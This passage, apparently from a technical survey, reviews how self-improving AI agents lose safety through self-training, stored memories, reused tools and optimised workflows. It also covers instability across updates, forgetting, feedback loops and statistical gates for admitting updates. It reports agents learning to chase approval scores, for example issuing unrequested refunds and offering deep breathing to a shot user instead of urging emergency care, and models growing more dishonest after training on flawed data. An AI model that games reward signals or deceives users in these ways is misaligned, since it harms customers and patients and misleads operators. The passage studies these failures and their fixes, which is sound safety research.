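Later results confirm that this can happen, but how much safety is lost varies a lot. In the fine-tuning tests already described, harmless dialogue summaries made Llama-2-7B-Chat much less safe, while harmless news topics barely affected Qwen2.5-7B. An operator therefore can't predict how much safety a model will lose just from knowing that the data is harmless.

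Developers chose the data in those experiments, but a self-improving agent produces much of its own data, so people have less chance to inspect it or add safety examples. Shao and colleagues call self-improvement that leads to unintended or harmful behaviour "misevolution". They looked for it in agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow.

### When the weights change

Absolute Zero is a training method in which one model invents coding problems and then solves them. A Python interpreter checks the solutions, and the model earns rewards for correct answers and for setting problems it can learn from. Shao and colleagues tested four models before and after this training. The first three columns give the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge model rated safe. The last column gives the share of 160 requests for malicious code that the model refused.

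| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | Refusals on RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B Base | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B Base | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

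Safety got worse in all fourteen comparisons, while the models became better at mathematics. The 7B Coder's accuracy on MATH500, for example, rose from 54.0% to 72.6%. None of the four models was very safe to begin with, so the table provides little evidence of how much safety a carefully safety-trained model would lose. But Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger, instruction-tuned model, also became less safe after training on model-generated planning tasks.

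Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero on the two 7B models for 200 steps and measured safety on HarmBench every ten steps. Safety declined gradually during training. If a model lost 7 percentage points steadily over 200 steps, it would handle only one or two fewer of HarmBench's 400 requests safely after each ten steps. Comparing each version with the one just before it could easily miss a change that small.

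They also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen and trains on software-generated tasks of increasing difficulty. Across 140 risky situations, how often it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after training. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving reCAPTCHA. Some of the overall increase may reflect greater skill, because an agent that finishes more tasks will also finish more unsafe ones. SEAgent's success rate on harmless tasks in a code editor, for instance, rose from 13.0% to 40.5%. But skill doesn't explain why the trained agent carried out harmful instructions that the original had explicitly refused. In one example, it began hiding a horrifying picture in an ordinary video to frighten viewers.

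### When only the memory changes

An agent can become less safe even if its weights stay the same. SE-Agent is a coding agent that summarises lessons from earlier tasks and reads them when it starts a new one. Shao and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds on 50 software repairs, and then gave it the 160 requests for malicious code. It had refused 159 of them (99.4%) without the lessons, but refused 87 (54.4%) with them. Successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. In the other 40 cases with the lessons, the agent didn't refuse, but its response didn't count as a successful attack either.

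The lessons raised the agent's completion rate on the 50 repairs from 46% to 60%, as intended, and they came from ordinary software work, not from malware. But the prompt with the lessons was also longer and included an instruction to use them. Either difference might have weakened the agent's refusals.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of prompt length in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Working separately from Shao and colleagues, they gave seven models memories from harmless web or household tasks, then tested them with harmful requests from three benchmarks. With a fixed set of memories, attack success rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark. In a second experiment, the agents kept adding memories as they worked. For five of these models, they then removed the memories and padded the system instructions to the same length. The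 table gives attack success rates on harmful web tasks from BrowserART and harmful household tasks from SafeAgentBench.

| Model | Web: no memories | Web: memories | Web: padding | Household: no memories | Household: memories | Household: padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 51.0% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% | 22.0% | 17.0% | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
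| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.0% | 64.0% | 49.0% | 24.5% | 32.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 25.3% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% | 79.0% | 68.0% | 15.6% | 24.5% | 16.0% |

Padding had little effect, so the content of the memories must account for most of the increase. Retrieving more memories for each request also made GPT-4o less safe, although all of them were harmless. Attack success generally rose early and stayed high, and safety was still declining in runs of up to 800 steps.

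The researchers then read cases where a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. On the web tasks, more than 80% of these changes for every model came from memories that showed how to carry out actions. Some of those actions were harmless only in their original setting, such as lighting a flame in a kitchen. In other cases, the agent was no less cautious than before, but the memory helped it format its output correctly, so it completed a harmful task it had previously failed at. These cases are still dangerous, and they made up 39% of the changes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the household tasks.

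In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) assessed thirteen models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, across a range of risks. They concluded that agents still learned from their memories to exploit rewards and still reused unsafe tools at "non-negligible levels". Several of these researchers also worked on the misevolution study, so this isn't an independent replication. More encouragingly, agents that changed their own configurations as a result of taking part in Moltbook, an online community for AI agents, didn't appear to become less safe. None of these tests covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which Pu and colleagues cite as examples of recent progress.

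### Learning what earns approval

A refund agent will handle many more refund requests than requests for malware. To test what an agent learns from approval, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases by hand, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The agent's prompt contained six invented past interactions, three successful and three unsuccessful. The customer service prompt defined success as a customer satisfaction score of at least 90 and listed how often each available action had succeeded.

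One customer asked only, "What is your exchange policy?" According to the records, refunds had earned high scores even from customers with simple questions, while explanations of policy had earned low ones. The agent issued a refund. In a medical case, when a user had been shot, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. In a similar case, Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call the emergency services immediately. It noted that advice to go to hospital had scored badly, but reasoned that a life-threatening injury mattered more than the score.

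Without memory, none of the seven models acted unsafely in any of the cases. With the invented records, they acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average over three runs. The table shows how many of the ten cases in each field a judge model rated unsafe in one of those runs. Human reviewers disagreed with the judge on at most two of the 40 cases for any model.

| Model | Sales | Customer service | Medicine | Finance |
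|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

All the models did poorly in customer service. Even GPT-5, which the records didn't affect in sales and finance, made eight unsafe choices in customer service. Shao and colleagues suggest that requests involving a crime or a threat to life trigger a model's safety training, but routine service requests don't. If so, general safety training will do little to protect a retailer from careless refunds.

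These cases measure how readily a model follows misleading records, but not how often a deployed agent would accumulate them. A separate simulation comes closer to measuring that. The service agent started with an empty memory and handled 100 requests from a simulated customer, while another agent rated its responses. Every ten rounds, Shao and colleagues tested the service agent on ten queries. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings.

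A single generous decision was apparently enough to teach the agent the habit, but the simulation used only one model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the raters may have been unusually likely to reward bad behaviour. The rating prompt printed in the paper describes a sales test in which the customer gives high marks only if the seller lies about a drone. If the raters in the refund simulation had a similar bias, the agent might learn the habit more slowly from real customers, or not at all.

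### New tools and workflows

Agents can also save code they have written and reuse it as a tool. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first unpacked an ordinary archive file, then had to unpack another that might contain a file path designed to overwrite something outside the intended folder. Across eight models, the second task went wrong in 65.5% of cases on average. In about half of these failures, the saved tool was sound but the agent left out a safety check when using it.

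In another example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, and later used it on medical records. The tool left in patients' ages and postal codes, which could be enough to identify them. The refund agent might similarly reuse a tool written for domestic orders that skips a check needed for foreign ones. But the experiment doesn't compare agents that reuse tools with agents that start from scratch, so some of the failures may be ordinary insecure programming.

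In another test, agents had to turn existing software projects into tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular projects, making 371 samples. The most cautious model refused 7.28% of them and the least cautious refused 0.27%. But the prompt told the agents to read mainly the project's description and use the code only for reference, and anyone following those instructions would be likely to miss a hidden attack.

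The workflow experiment used AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to organise a model's work. The initial workflow produced one answer in a single step. After 20 rounds of optimisation on harmless programming problems, the workflow produced three answers and combined them. Accuracy on those problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. On requests for malicious code, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

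The optimised workflow contained no harmful instruction. Its final step favoured detailed answers, so it tended to pick working malware over a refusal. If each answer independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the final step returned a refusal only when all three answers were refusals, the workflow would refuse 0.363³, or about 4.8%, of requests. That is close to the measured 5.6%, although repeated answers to the same request are rarely independent. A retailer could see the same effect if its system drafted three decisions on each refund and chose the one customers would like best.

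### How much safety the fixes restored

Shao and colleagues tried a simple fix for each kind of change. After self-training, they trained the 7B Base model further on 1,000 pairs of better and worse answers from a safety dataset. For memory, they told the agent that past experiences were for reference only and that it must decide independently. For the workflow, they added an instruction at the final step to avoid unsafe answers. The last column shows how much of the lost safety each fix recovered.

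| What had changed | Measure | Before | After self-improvement | After the fix | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe responses on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Memory (coding) | Refusals of malicious coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Memory (approval cases) | Unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Workflow | Refusals of malicious coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

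The extra training looks most successful, but it had the smallest safety loss to reverse, and its gain amounts to 13 of HarmBench's 400 requests. It also needed safety data from outside the agent. The memory instruction didn't reduce performance, since the coding agent still completed 60% of its repairs. But nearly three quarters of the safety loss remained, and Liu and colleagues likewise found that safety reminders gave only superficial protection.

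A warning worked better for outside software. Prompting the agents to assess a project's safety and reject it if it seemed unsafe raised Qwen3-235B's refusal rate from 7.28% to 69.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 2.70% to 68.5%. Both models still accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects. For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues recommend scanning the code before saving it and having a second model check it before each reuse, but they didn't test this.

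These experiments also stop once the repair is done, whereas a deployed agent would go on learning. According to a survey cited by Pu and colleagues, there is little evidence on whether repairs last as an agent keeps learning. Training methods that limit the loss of safety in the first place may be a better option when an agent learns by updating its weights, but they don't apply when it learns by storing memories.

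### When the training data really is bad

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure computer code, and the models then behaved badly in areas unrelated to programming. This broad change in behaviour after narrow training is called emergent misalignment. The researchers chose the insecure examples deliberately, whereas in misevolution the harm is an unintended side effect of trying to do the job better.

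The two can overlap if bad examples get into an agent's experience by accident. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on answers containing errors in mathematics, programming or medicine. They then tested whether the models, when put under pressure, contradicted what they had said when asked neutrally. All four became more dishonest, and subtle errors often did about as much damage as severe ones.

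The researchers then mixed wrong medical answers into a set of general-purpose training examples that people had checked. Dishonesty fell as the share of wrong answers fell, but even at 1% it was about 30 percentage points above the original level in Qwen3-235B and 24 points above it in Seed-OSS-36B. The clean data may have caused some of this increase, because the study compared the trained models with the original ones, not with models trained only on clean data.

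The refund agent in the running example makes 6 unauthorised refunds per 1,000 requests. If the retailer fine-tuned it on all its past conversations, about 0.6% of the examples would contain the wrong decision, not far below the contamination rate that Liu and colleagues tested. Wrong refunds may not affect a model the way wrong medical advice does, but the retailer can't assume that a few mistakes among a thousand good examples are harmless.

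User approval can also introduce bad examples into training data. Liu and colleagues simulated conversations with biased users and trained models on the responses those users liked. These models became more dishonest than models trained on the preferences of normal users. The difference was larger with supervised fine-tuning than with a method that learns from preferences.

### Why safety is lost

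One explanation, suggested by Shao and colleagues, is that safety training is often shallow, so further training for another goal can erase a model's refusals. They examined the problems and solutions that a model had generated during Absolute Zero training and found nothing harmful. They then used the correct solutions for supervised fine-tuning of the original 7B Coder model. Its rate of safe responses fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning. Harmful content therefore can't explain the loss, and the training method matters. Supervised fine-tuning may have moved the model further from its starting point, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

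Overwriting can't explain why the models became less safe with memory, because their weights never changed and they still refused without the memories. Zhao and colleagues think the memories lacked a safety signal. The memories came from completed tasks, so they showed the agent how to proceed but not when to stop.

To test this, Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the harmless memories. When the added memories showed the agent carrying out harmful tasks, attack success rose further. When they showed it refusing, attack success rose much less, even if the agent also had memories of carrying out harmful tasks. But the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had become too ready to refuse. A retailer that stores examples of correct refusals would also need to store similar cases in which the agent should pay, just as it would in fine-tuning.

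Misleading records that linked refunds to high scores, rather than a lack of refusals, explain why an agent would give a refund to someone who had only asked about exchanges. Adding more refusals to the agent's memory might make it stricter in general without correcting the false link. The retailer would do better to remove the records of improper refunds, or to mark them as mistakes whatever the customer thought of them.

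The retailer can often find out which explanation applies by rerunning a bad case without the agent's memory. If the agent now handles the case correctly, the memory is the likely cause. If it still pays the wrong person, the retailer can try earlier versions of the weights, and then of the instructions and tools.

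## Why can behaviour become unstable across updates?

An agent can follow every rule and still become hard to rely on. Suppose a retailer's refund agent responds to reports of broken items by asking for a photograph in March, the receipt in April and both in May. The retailer's policy allows all three, so the agent passes a compliance test. But a customer who returns with only a photograph has to start again, and staff who take over a case no longer know what the agent has checked. An agent can also be stable but unsafe, for example if it always sends refunds for expired cards to the wrong account.

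Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) argue in *MUSCLE* that users form expectations about what a model can do, and that updates disrupt those expectations. In their view, even a change from one wrong answer to another is a problem, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake.

### How a better average hides losses

Suppose the retailer tests two versions of the agent on the same 1,000 past cases. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%.

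| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new version fixes 60 of the old version's 100 errors but makes 40 errors where the old version was correct. Half of its 80 errors are therefore new, and staff haven't learned to watch for them. This can't be seen from the two versions' average scores, since the same rise could come from 20 fixes and no new errors or from 100 fixes and 80 new errors.

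Researchers call these regressions negative flips and calculate their rate in two ways. Echterhoff and colleagues divide the number of flips by all cases, which gives 4.0% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the cases the old version got right, which gives 4.4%.

An update can raise a model's overall accuracy while making it worse at some questions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked successive versions of small models 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. Accuracy rose from 44.9% with Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% with Qwen 3, but while 306 questions improved by more than the estimated measurement error, 254 got worse. The model improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law, so a user with legal questions would have been better off with the old version.

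Cacioli also shuffled the version labels at random, which produced up to 299 losses, so the 254 losses are not unusual by that test. But if the shuffle swaps a question's whole set of answers between versions, it can reverse a change without removing it. At least half of the changed questions shifted by at least nine answers in ten, which is too much for sampling chance to explain.

### Training the new version to keep old successes

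During training, developers can penalise a model for losing correct answers that its previous version gave. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), Xie and colleagues framed this as a constrained problem, where the rate of such losses (the negative flip rate) must be zero or stay below a limit. They then relaxed the constraint into a training term that draws the new model towards the old one's answers.

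MUSCLE, which Echterhoff and colleagues developed at Apple, extended this approach to models that generate text. It deals with an operator who replaces the base model and has to retrain the adapter for a particular task:

1. The operator trains an adapter for the new base model in the usual way.
2. A copy of that adapter, called the compatibility adapter, trains further on the same examples.
3. Wherever the copy predicts the correct next token, training moves its probabilities towards those of the new model.
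4. Wherever it predicts the wrong token, training moves them towards those of the old model.

When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday understanding, rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of all answers went from right to wrong. The MUSCLE method cut these negative flips to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. Negative flips fell by 41% while total errors fell by about a quarter, so general improvement in the model doesn't fully explain the drop in flips.

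MUSCLE helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one. Between Phi 1.5 and Phi 2, negative flips on the same test rose slightly, from 3.1% to 3.3%. On school mathematics, MUSCLE lowered Phi 1.5's accuracy from 30.0% to 27.0%, presumably because Phi 1, which had solved only 3.4% of the problems, was a poor teacher. Successive versions of a self-improving agent will often be similar in accuracy, and the method worked best on such pairs. However, it also preserves some familiar mistakes. Echterhoff and colleagues count that as a benefit to users, but a retailer wouldn't want an updated agent to keep issuing unauthorised refunds.

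*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) presents a later method for image classifiers. Adding new categories pushes the existing ones closer together, so a small shift can make a correct answer wrong. The method tries to keep the existing categories apart.

Sheng and Lu asked instead whether an operator could spot a likely negative flip during use and send the case back to the old version. They tested five updates within model families, and one larger jump, on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. No warning signal worked best in every case. On one multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence ranked a lost answer as riskier than a retained one 82% to 85% of the time, but only among questions the old model had got right, and the operator of a live agent doesn't know which those are. Across all questions, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%,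 where 50% is chance.

They then sent the riskiest 10% of cases to the old model. Of the three examples they discuss, only one produced a clear net gain. In that example, the signal caught 5 of 17 negative flips, and accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points, or three problems out of 164. A fallback can do more harm than good because the old model gets some cases wrong that the new one would have got right.

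### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a model on a new task can make it worse at tasks it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If the retailer trains the refund agent on lost parcels, training changes weights that the agent also uses for damaged goods. Training on the lost-parcel data doesn't penalise the agent for getting worse at handling damaged goods.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a way to predict forgetting without testing old skills. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Across these experiments they trained dozens of versions with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning (GRPO without a KL penalty). They measured the language model's forgetting as the drop in its scores on six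 unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and programming. Both methods could do well on the new task, but reinforcement learning left the old scores nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

The best predictor of forgetting was

KL(π₀ ‖ π), averaged over prompts from the new task,

where π₀ is the model before training and π is the model afterwards. A curve based on this number accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models (R² = 0.71) and 96% in a small image network. In the image network, measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%.

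The image experiment suggests why the training method matters. The researchers took a network that could recognise digits and clothing and retrained it to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many solutions were equally accurate. Reinforcement learning strengthened correct answers that the network already tended to give, while supervised fine-tuning pulled it towards whichever labels the researchers had chosen. When they chose the labels that gave perfect accuracy with the smallest KL divergence from the old model, the network forgot less after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning, so the distance from the old model mattered more than the algorithm.

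For the retailer, this implies that training on forty conversations corrected in a staff member's own style might cause more forgetting than training on forty that the agent wrote and a check approved. But Shenfeld and colleagues can't explain the mechanism, and they haven't tested the largest models. Each of their experiments added only one task, whereas a deployed agent learns several in sequence.

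Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) agree in *Retaining by Doing* that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, and attribute this to training on responses that the current model has just written. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most of their tests. Supervised fine-tuning forgot much less when the model wrote fresh training responses before each pass through the data, but responses written only once, by the initial model, weren't enough.

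The advantage may not last over many tasks. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that read images and text on five recent tasks in sequence, from medical questions to financial charts. Reinforcement learning still caused catastrophic forgetting, and GRPO's KL penalty slowed new learning without preventing it. They argue that divergence on the new task predicts forgetting only if the new and old tasks are similar. What matters is divergence on the old tasks. For a task scored from 0 to 1, they show that the average score can change by at most

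√(H · D / 2),

where H is the maximum number of tokens in a response and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. If H is 200 and D is 0.0001, the agent can lose at most 10 percentage points. To guarantee a loss of no more than one point, D would have to be a millionth. The guarantee is therefore very strict, but the retailer can at least measure D, because it has an archive of old cases. A KL limit computed only on lost parcels could miss a large change in how the agent handles damaged goods.

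### When the agent changes its own customers

An agent's updates can also change the cases it receives. If the refund agent becomes more lenient, people hear about it and more of them file claims. The next update trains the agent on those claims, which may make it even more lenient, or much stricter if many turn out to be false.

The theory of such feedback is called performative prediction, because a prediction helps to bring about the data that later tests it. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) summarises the main result, by Perdomo and colleagues (2020). Let D(θ) be the distribution of cases that arrive when the agent has weights θ. The result assumes that

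W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

W₁, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far one would have to move the cases in one distribution, on average, to turn it into the other. The sensitivity ε is therefore a limit on how strongly the cases respond to a change in the agent. If the agent retrains fully on each new distribution, it is certain to settle when

ε < γ/β.

γ and β describe the loss that training minimises. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ in every direction, like a bowl, so it has a single lowest point. β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss, which determines how training adjusts the weights, can change as the cases or the weights change. When the condition holds, each round shrinks the agent's distance from a stable point by at least a constant factor.

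Suppose a simplified agent has one adjustable number, θ. It pays claims of up to θ pounds without asking for evidence, and each month it resets θ to the average amount claimed. Customers respond to the limit, so the average claim is 20 + εθ. With half the squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1, so the agent should settle if ε is below 1. Starting from £20 with ε = 0.5, the limit goes to £30, £35 and £37.50, and settles at £40. With ε = 1.1, it goes to £42, £66.20 and £92.82, and keeps rising. Even in the stable case, £40 isn't necessarily a good limit, only the one that retraining no longer changes.

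Language models may not satisfy these assumptions. An adapter, for example, adds the product BA to a model's frozen weights. Doubling every value in B and halving every value in A leaves the product unchanged, so the agent behaves as before. The loss is flat in that direction, which makes γ zero, so no positive ε is small enough. Customers may also react abruptly. After a tiny change in the agent, one popular post about easy refunds could bring a surge of claims, which no small ε would describe.

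*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* notes that an agent may still settle when the theorem's assumptions are broken, but this is no longer guaranteed. It also cites a version of the theory for reinforcement learning in which strong enough regularisation (an extra term in the training objective) restores convergence. Smaller updates should give the retailer more time to see how customers respond, although the theorem doesn't specify how small they need to be.

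### Learning from its own output

A model that trains on its own text can lose variety. According to the same paper, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that when models train repeatedly on earlier versions' output, rare outputs disappear and the rest become more alike, an effect known as model collapse. If an agent needs an unusual kind of response in one case in 500, a training set of 1,000 of its conversations has about a 14% chance of containing no example. If the agent then stops giving that response, its later conversations won't contain one either.

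Keeping real data prevents the worst of this. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that the error stays bounded, however many rounds of training there are, if developers add generated data to the original data instead of replacing it. Fu and colleagues (2025) derived a limit on the total drift after t rounds when a constant share α of the data is real. It is proportional to

(1 − (1 − α)ᵗ)/α.

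With 10% real data, this is 8.8 after 20 rounds and never exceeds 10. With almost no real data, it is nearly 20 after 20 rounds and keeps growing with each round.

Model collapse was found in pure self-training. Models forgot less when they trained on their own responses in studies that rewarded or kept only responses that passed a check, so the two findings may not conflict. The refund agent also receives requests from real customers, and these stay varied even if its replies don't. The retailer could train the agent on its own responses after checking them against the ledger and the courier's record, and mix in cases that staff handled. When the policy changes, the retailer would have to remove or correct old cases. Otherwise, the agent would keep learning the 60-day returns period after the retailer had cut it to 30 days.

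Agents that store skills instead of training their weights have a related problem. Pu and colleagues, citing 2026 work by Zhang and others, report that accumulated skills may impair both retrieval and task performance, possibly because a large library contains many similar entries. A search for the lost-parcel lesson might return three near-copies about late parcels, each of which was useful when the agent saved it. Replacing the retriever, the component that finds relevant documents, isn't necessarily safe, because *RAGFlip* (2026) examines how a new one can cause regressions on individual queries. The retailer should test the whole library as it grows, including whether the agent does better with fewer entries.

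### How to measure stability

The retailer first needs to know how much the agent's behaviour varies without an update. In *AskALCF*, Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) studied a support agent for users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory. When they reran an unchanged configuration, about a quarter of individual responses changed. In one run, 27 of 188 results changed, but the overall rate they were measuring moved by only 1.6 percentage points. Two repeats of an edit that didn't alter an instruction's meaning changed 9 and 11 of 171 diagnoses. Only two diagnoses changed both times, so the retailer can't remove the instability by excluding a fixed list of unreliable cases.

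In the example with 1,000 cases, the retailer could run the old version twice. If 25 cases go from right to wrong between those runs, the update may be responsible for only about 15 of the 40 losses. Running each case several times gives a clearer answer. In Cacioli's comparison of two Llama models, a single run marked 329 questions as changed, but ten runs showed no reliable change in 83 of them. The single run also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. Other figures in the paper imply a higher total for this pair, so the exact shares are uncertain. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question are enough for good reliability on that benchmark.

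Repeated runs also guard against mistaking chance for improvement. Suppose the retailer picks forty cases because the agent failed them, but the agent normally gets each one right 30% of the time. About twelve will pass on the next run without any update. Jiang and colleagues therefore compare the edited version with a fresh run of the unedited one, not with the run they used to choose the cases.

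The comparison should be case by case and cover what the agent did as well as whether it was right. An accuracy score would not detect the switch from photographs to receipts, since both are allowed. The retailer could record which evidence the agent requests, whether it hands the case to staff and how much it pays, then count the cases where any of these differ.

Developers need to compare each new version with the original as well as the previous version, because small losses can each pass an admission gate and still add up, much as safety declined gradually during Absolute Zero training. Comparing with only the original can also miss instability. If the third version corrects a mistake that the second introduced, it matches the first, even though customers have experienced two changes.

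An archive of fixed cases can't show how customers have changed, so the retailer should also run the agent's original version on recent claims, without letting it pay anyone. Suppose the agent approved 60% of claims in January and 70% in June. If January's version would have approved 68% of June's claims, most of the rise came from a change in the claims, though earlier lenient updates may have caused that change by attracting different claims.

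## What evidence should a change need before it is deployed?

An admission gate tests an update on a limited number of cases, so a good result may be luck. The candidate that resolved 730 of 1,000 refund requests and made 7 unauthorised refunds appeared to meet the retailer's 1% limit. But a version whose true rate was exactly 1% would make 7 or fewer about 22% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the retailer could accept at most 4 in 1,000, and even the current version, with 6, would fail. Testing more cases would help, because 28 in 4,000 would pass even though it is the same rate as 7 in 1,000.

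If the agent makes no unauthorised refunds in 299 test cases, that is enough to show with 95% confidence that its true rate is below 1%. An agent with a true rate of 1% would get through n cases without a violation with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. But requiring a clean record would reject many good candidates. A version with a true rate of 0.6% would pass only about 17% of the time.

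These calculations assume that the test cases are a random sample of the requests the agent will face, that reviewers recognise every violation, and that nobody used the cases to build the update.

### Training on some cases and testing on others

The last assumption often fails, because developers choose an update for doing well on the cases they have. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a general way to build learning algorithms that respect limits on behaviour, which they call Seldonian algorithms. The user supplies a function g, which is zero or less when a model's behaviour is acceptable, and a small probability δ. For training data D, the algorithm must satisfy

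Pr( g(alg(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

For the refund agent, g could be the true violation rate minus 0.01. If δ were 0.05 and the retailer repeated the whole procedure many times with new data, at most one run in twenty would return a version with a true violation rate above 1%.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, describe the usual design:

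1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Train a candidate on the first part.
3. Use the second part to compute an upper bound on g that holds with probability 1 − δ. If the bound is zero or less, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

The framework counts "no solution found" as a safe result, since the operator can keep the existing model. The user states the limit directly instead of guessing how large a penalty will enforce it. According to *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), a preprint by the same group, their earlier methods could impose only the requirement that performance should rise with high probability. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm certifies the model it returns but can't regulate one that another algorithm trained.

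Chittepu and colleagues applied the design to Safe RLHF, the method that trains a language model with separate reward and cost models. Their version trains against a stricter limit than the real one, so that the candidate is more likely to pass the final test:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ.

Here τ is the limit, and K depends on the required confidence and the number of cases, including the number set aside for the test. The final test computes the bound

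U = z̄ + t·s/√m,

where z̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the costs in m test cases, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. The candidate passes if U is at or below τ.

In 30 runs on a model with 1.5 billion weights, with a 10% chance of failure allowed, the new procedure never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, thirty successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. However, every candidate passed the final test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test catches unsafe ones. In single trials at each of five limits with a larger model, ordinary Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest limits and the new procedure exceeded none. The extra caution didn't seem to make responses less useful, since GPT-4 judged the new procedure's response more helpful on 55 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30.

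The guarantee applies to the scores of a learned cost model, so it inherits that model's mistakes. It also assumes that users' prompts don't change after training, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge.

Their test is also unreliable when violations are rare. It assumes that the average cost is roughly normally distributed, and a sample without violations has a standard deviation of zero. If the retailer counted violations as 0 or 1 and saw none in 50 cases, U would be zero and the candidate would pass, although an agent with a 2% violation rate has a 36% chance of producing such a sample. Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative. It doesn't assume normality, but it would require almost 15,000 clean cases to establish a rate below 1%. The exact calculation that gave 299 is a better choice for yes-or-no violations.

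### Testing one change after another

An agent that proposes an update every week makes about fifty proposals a year. If all fifty are useless and the gate has an independent 5% chance of wrongly admitting each one, the chance that it admits at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

If the retailer knew in advance that there would be fifty tests, it could allow each a 0.1% chance of error, which would keep the total at 5%. A deployed agent may go on proposing changes indefinitely, so its operator needs a budget that never runs out. One option is to give the k-th test the share

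αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)].

With δ = 0.05, the first three tests have allowed false-positive probabilities of 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the total stays at or below 5% however many tests there are. The probability of ever admitting a useless change is therefore at most 5%.

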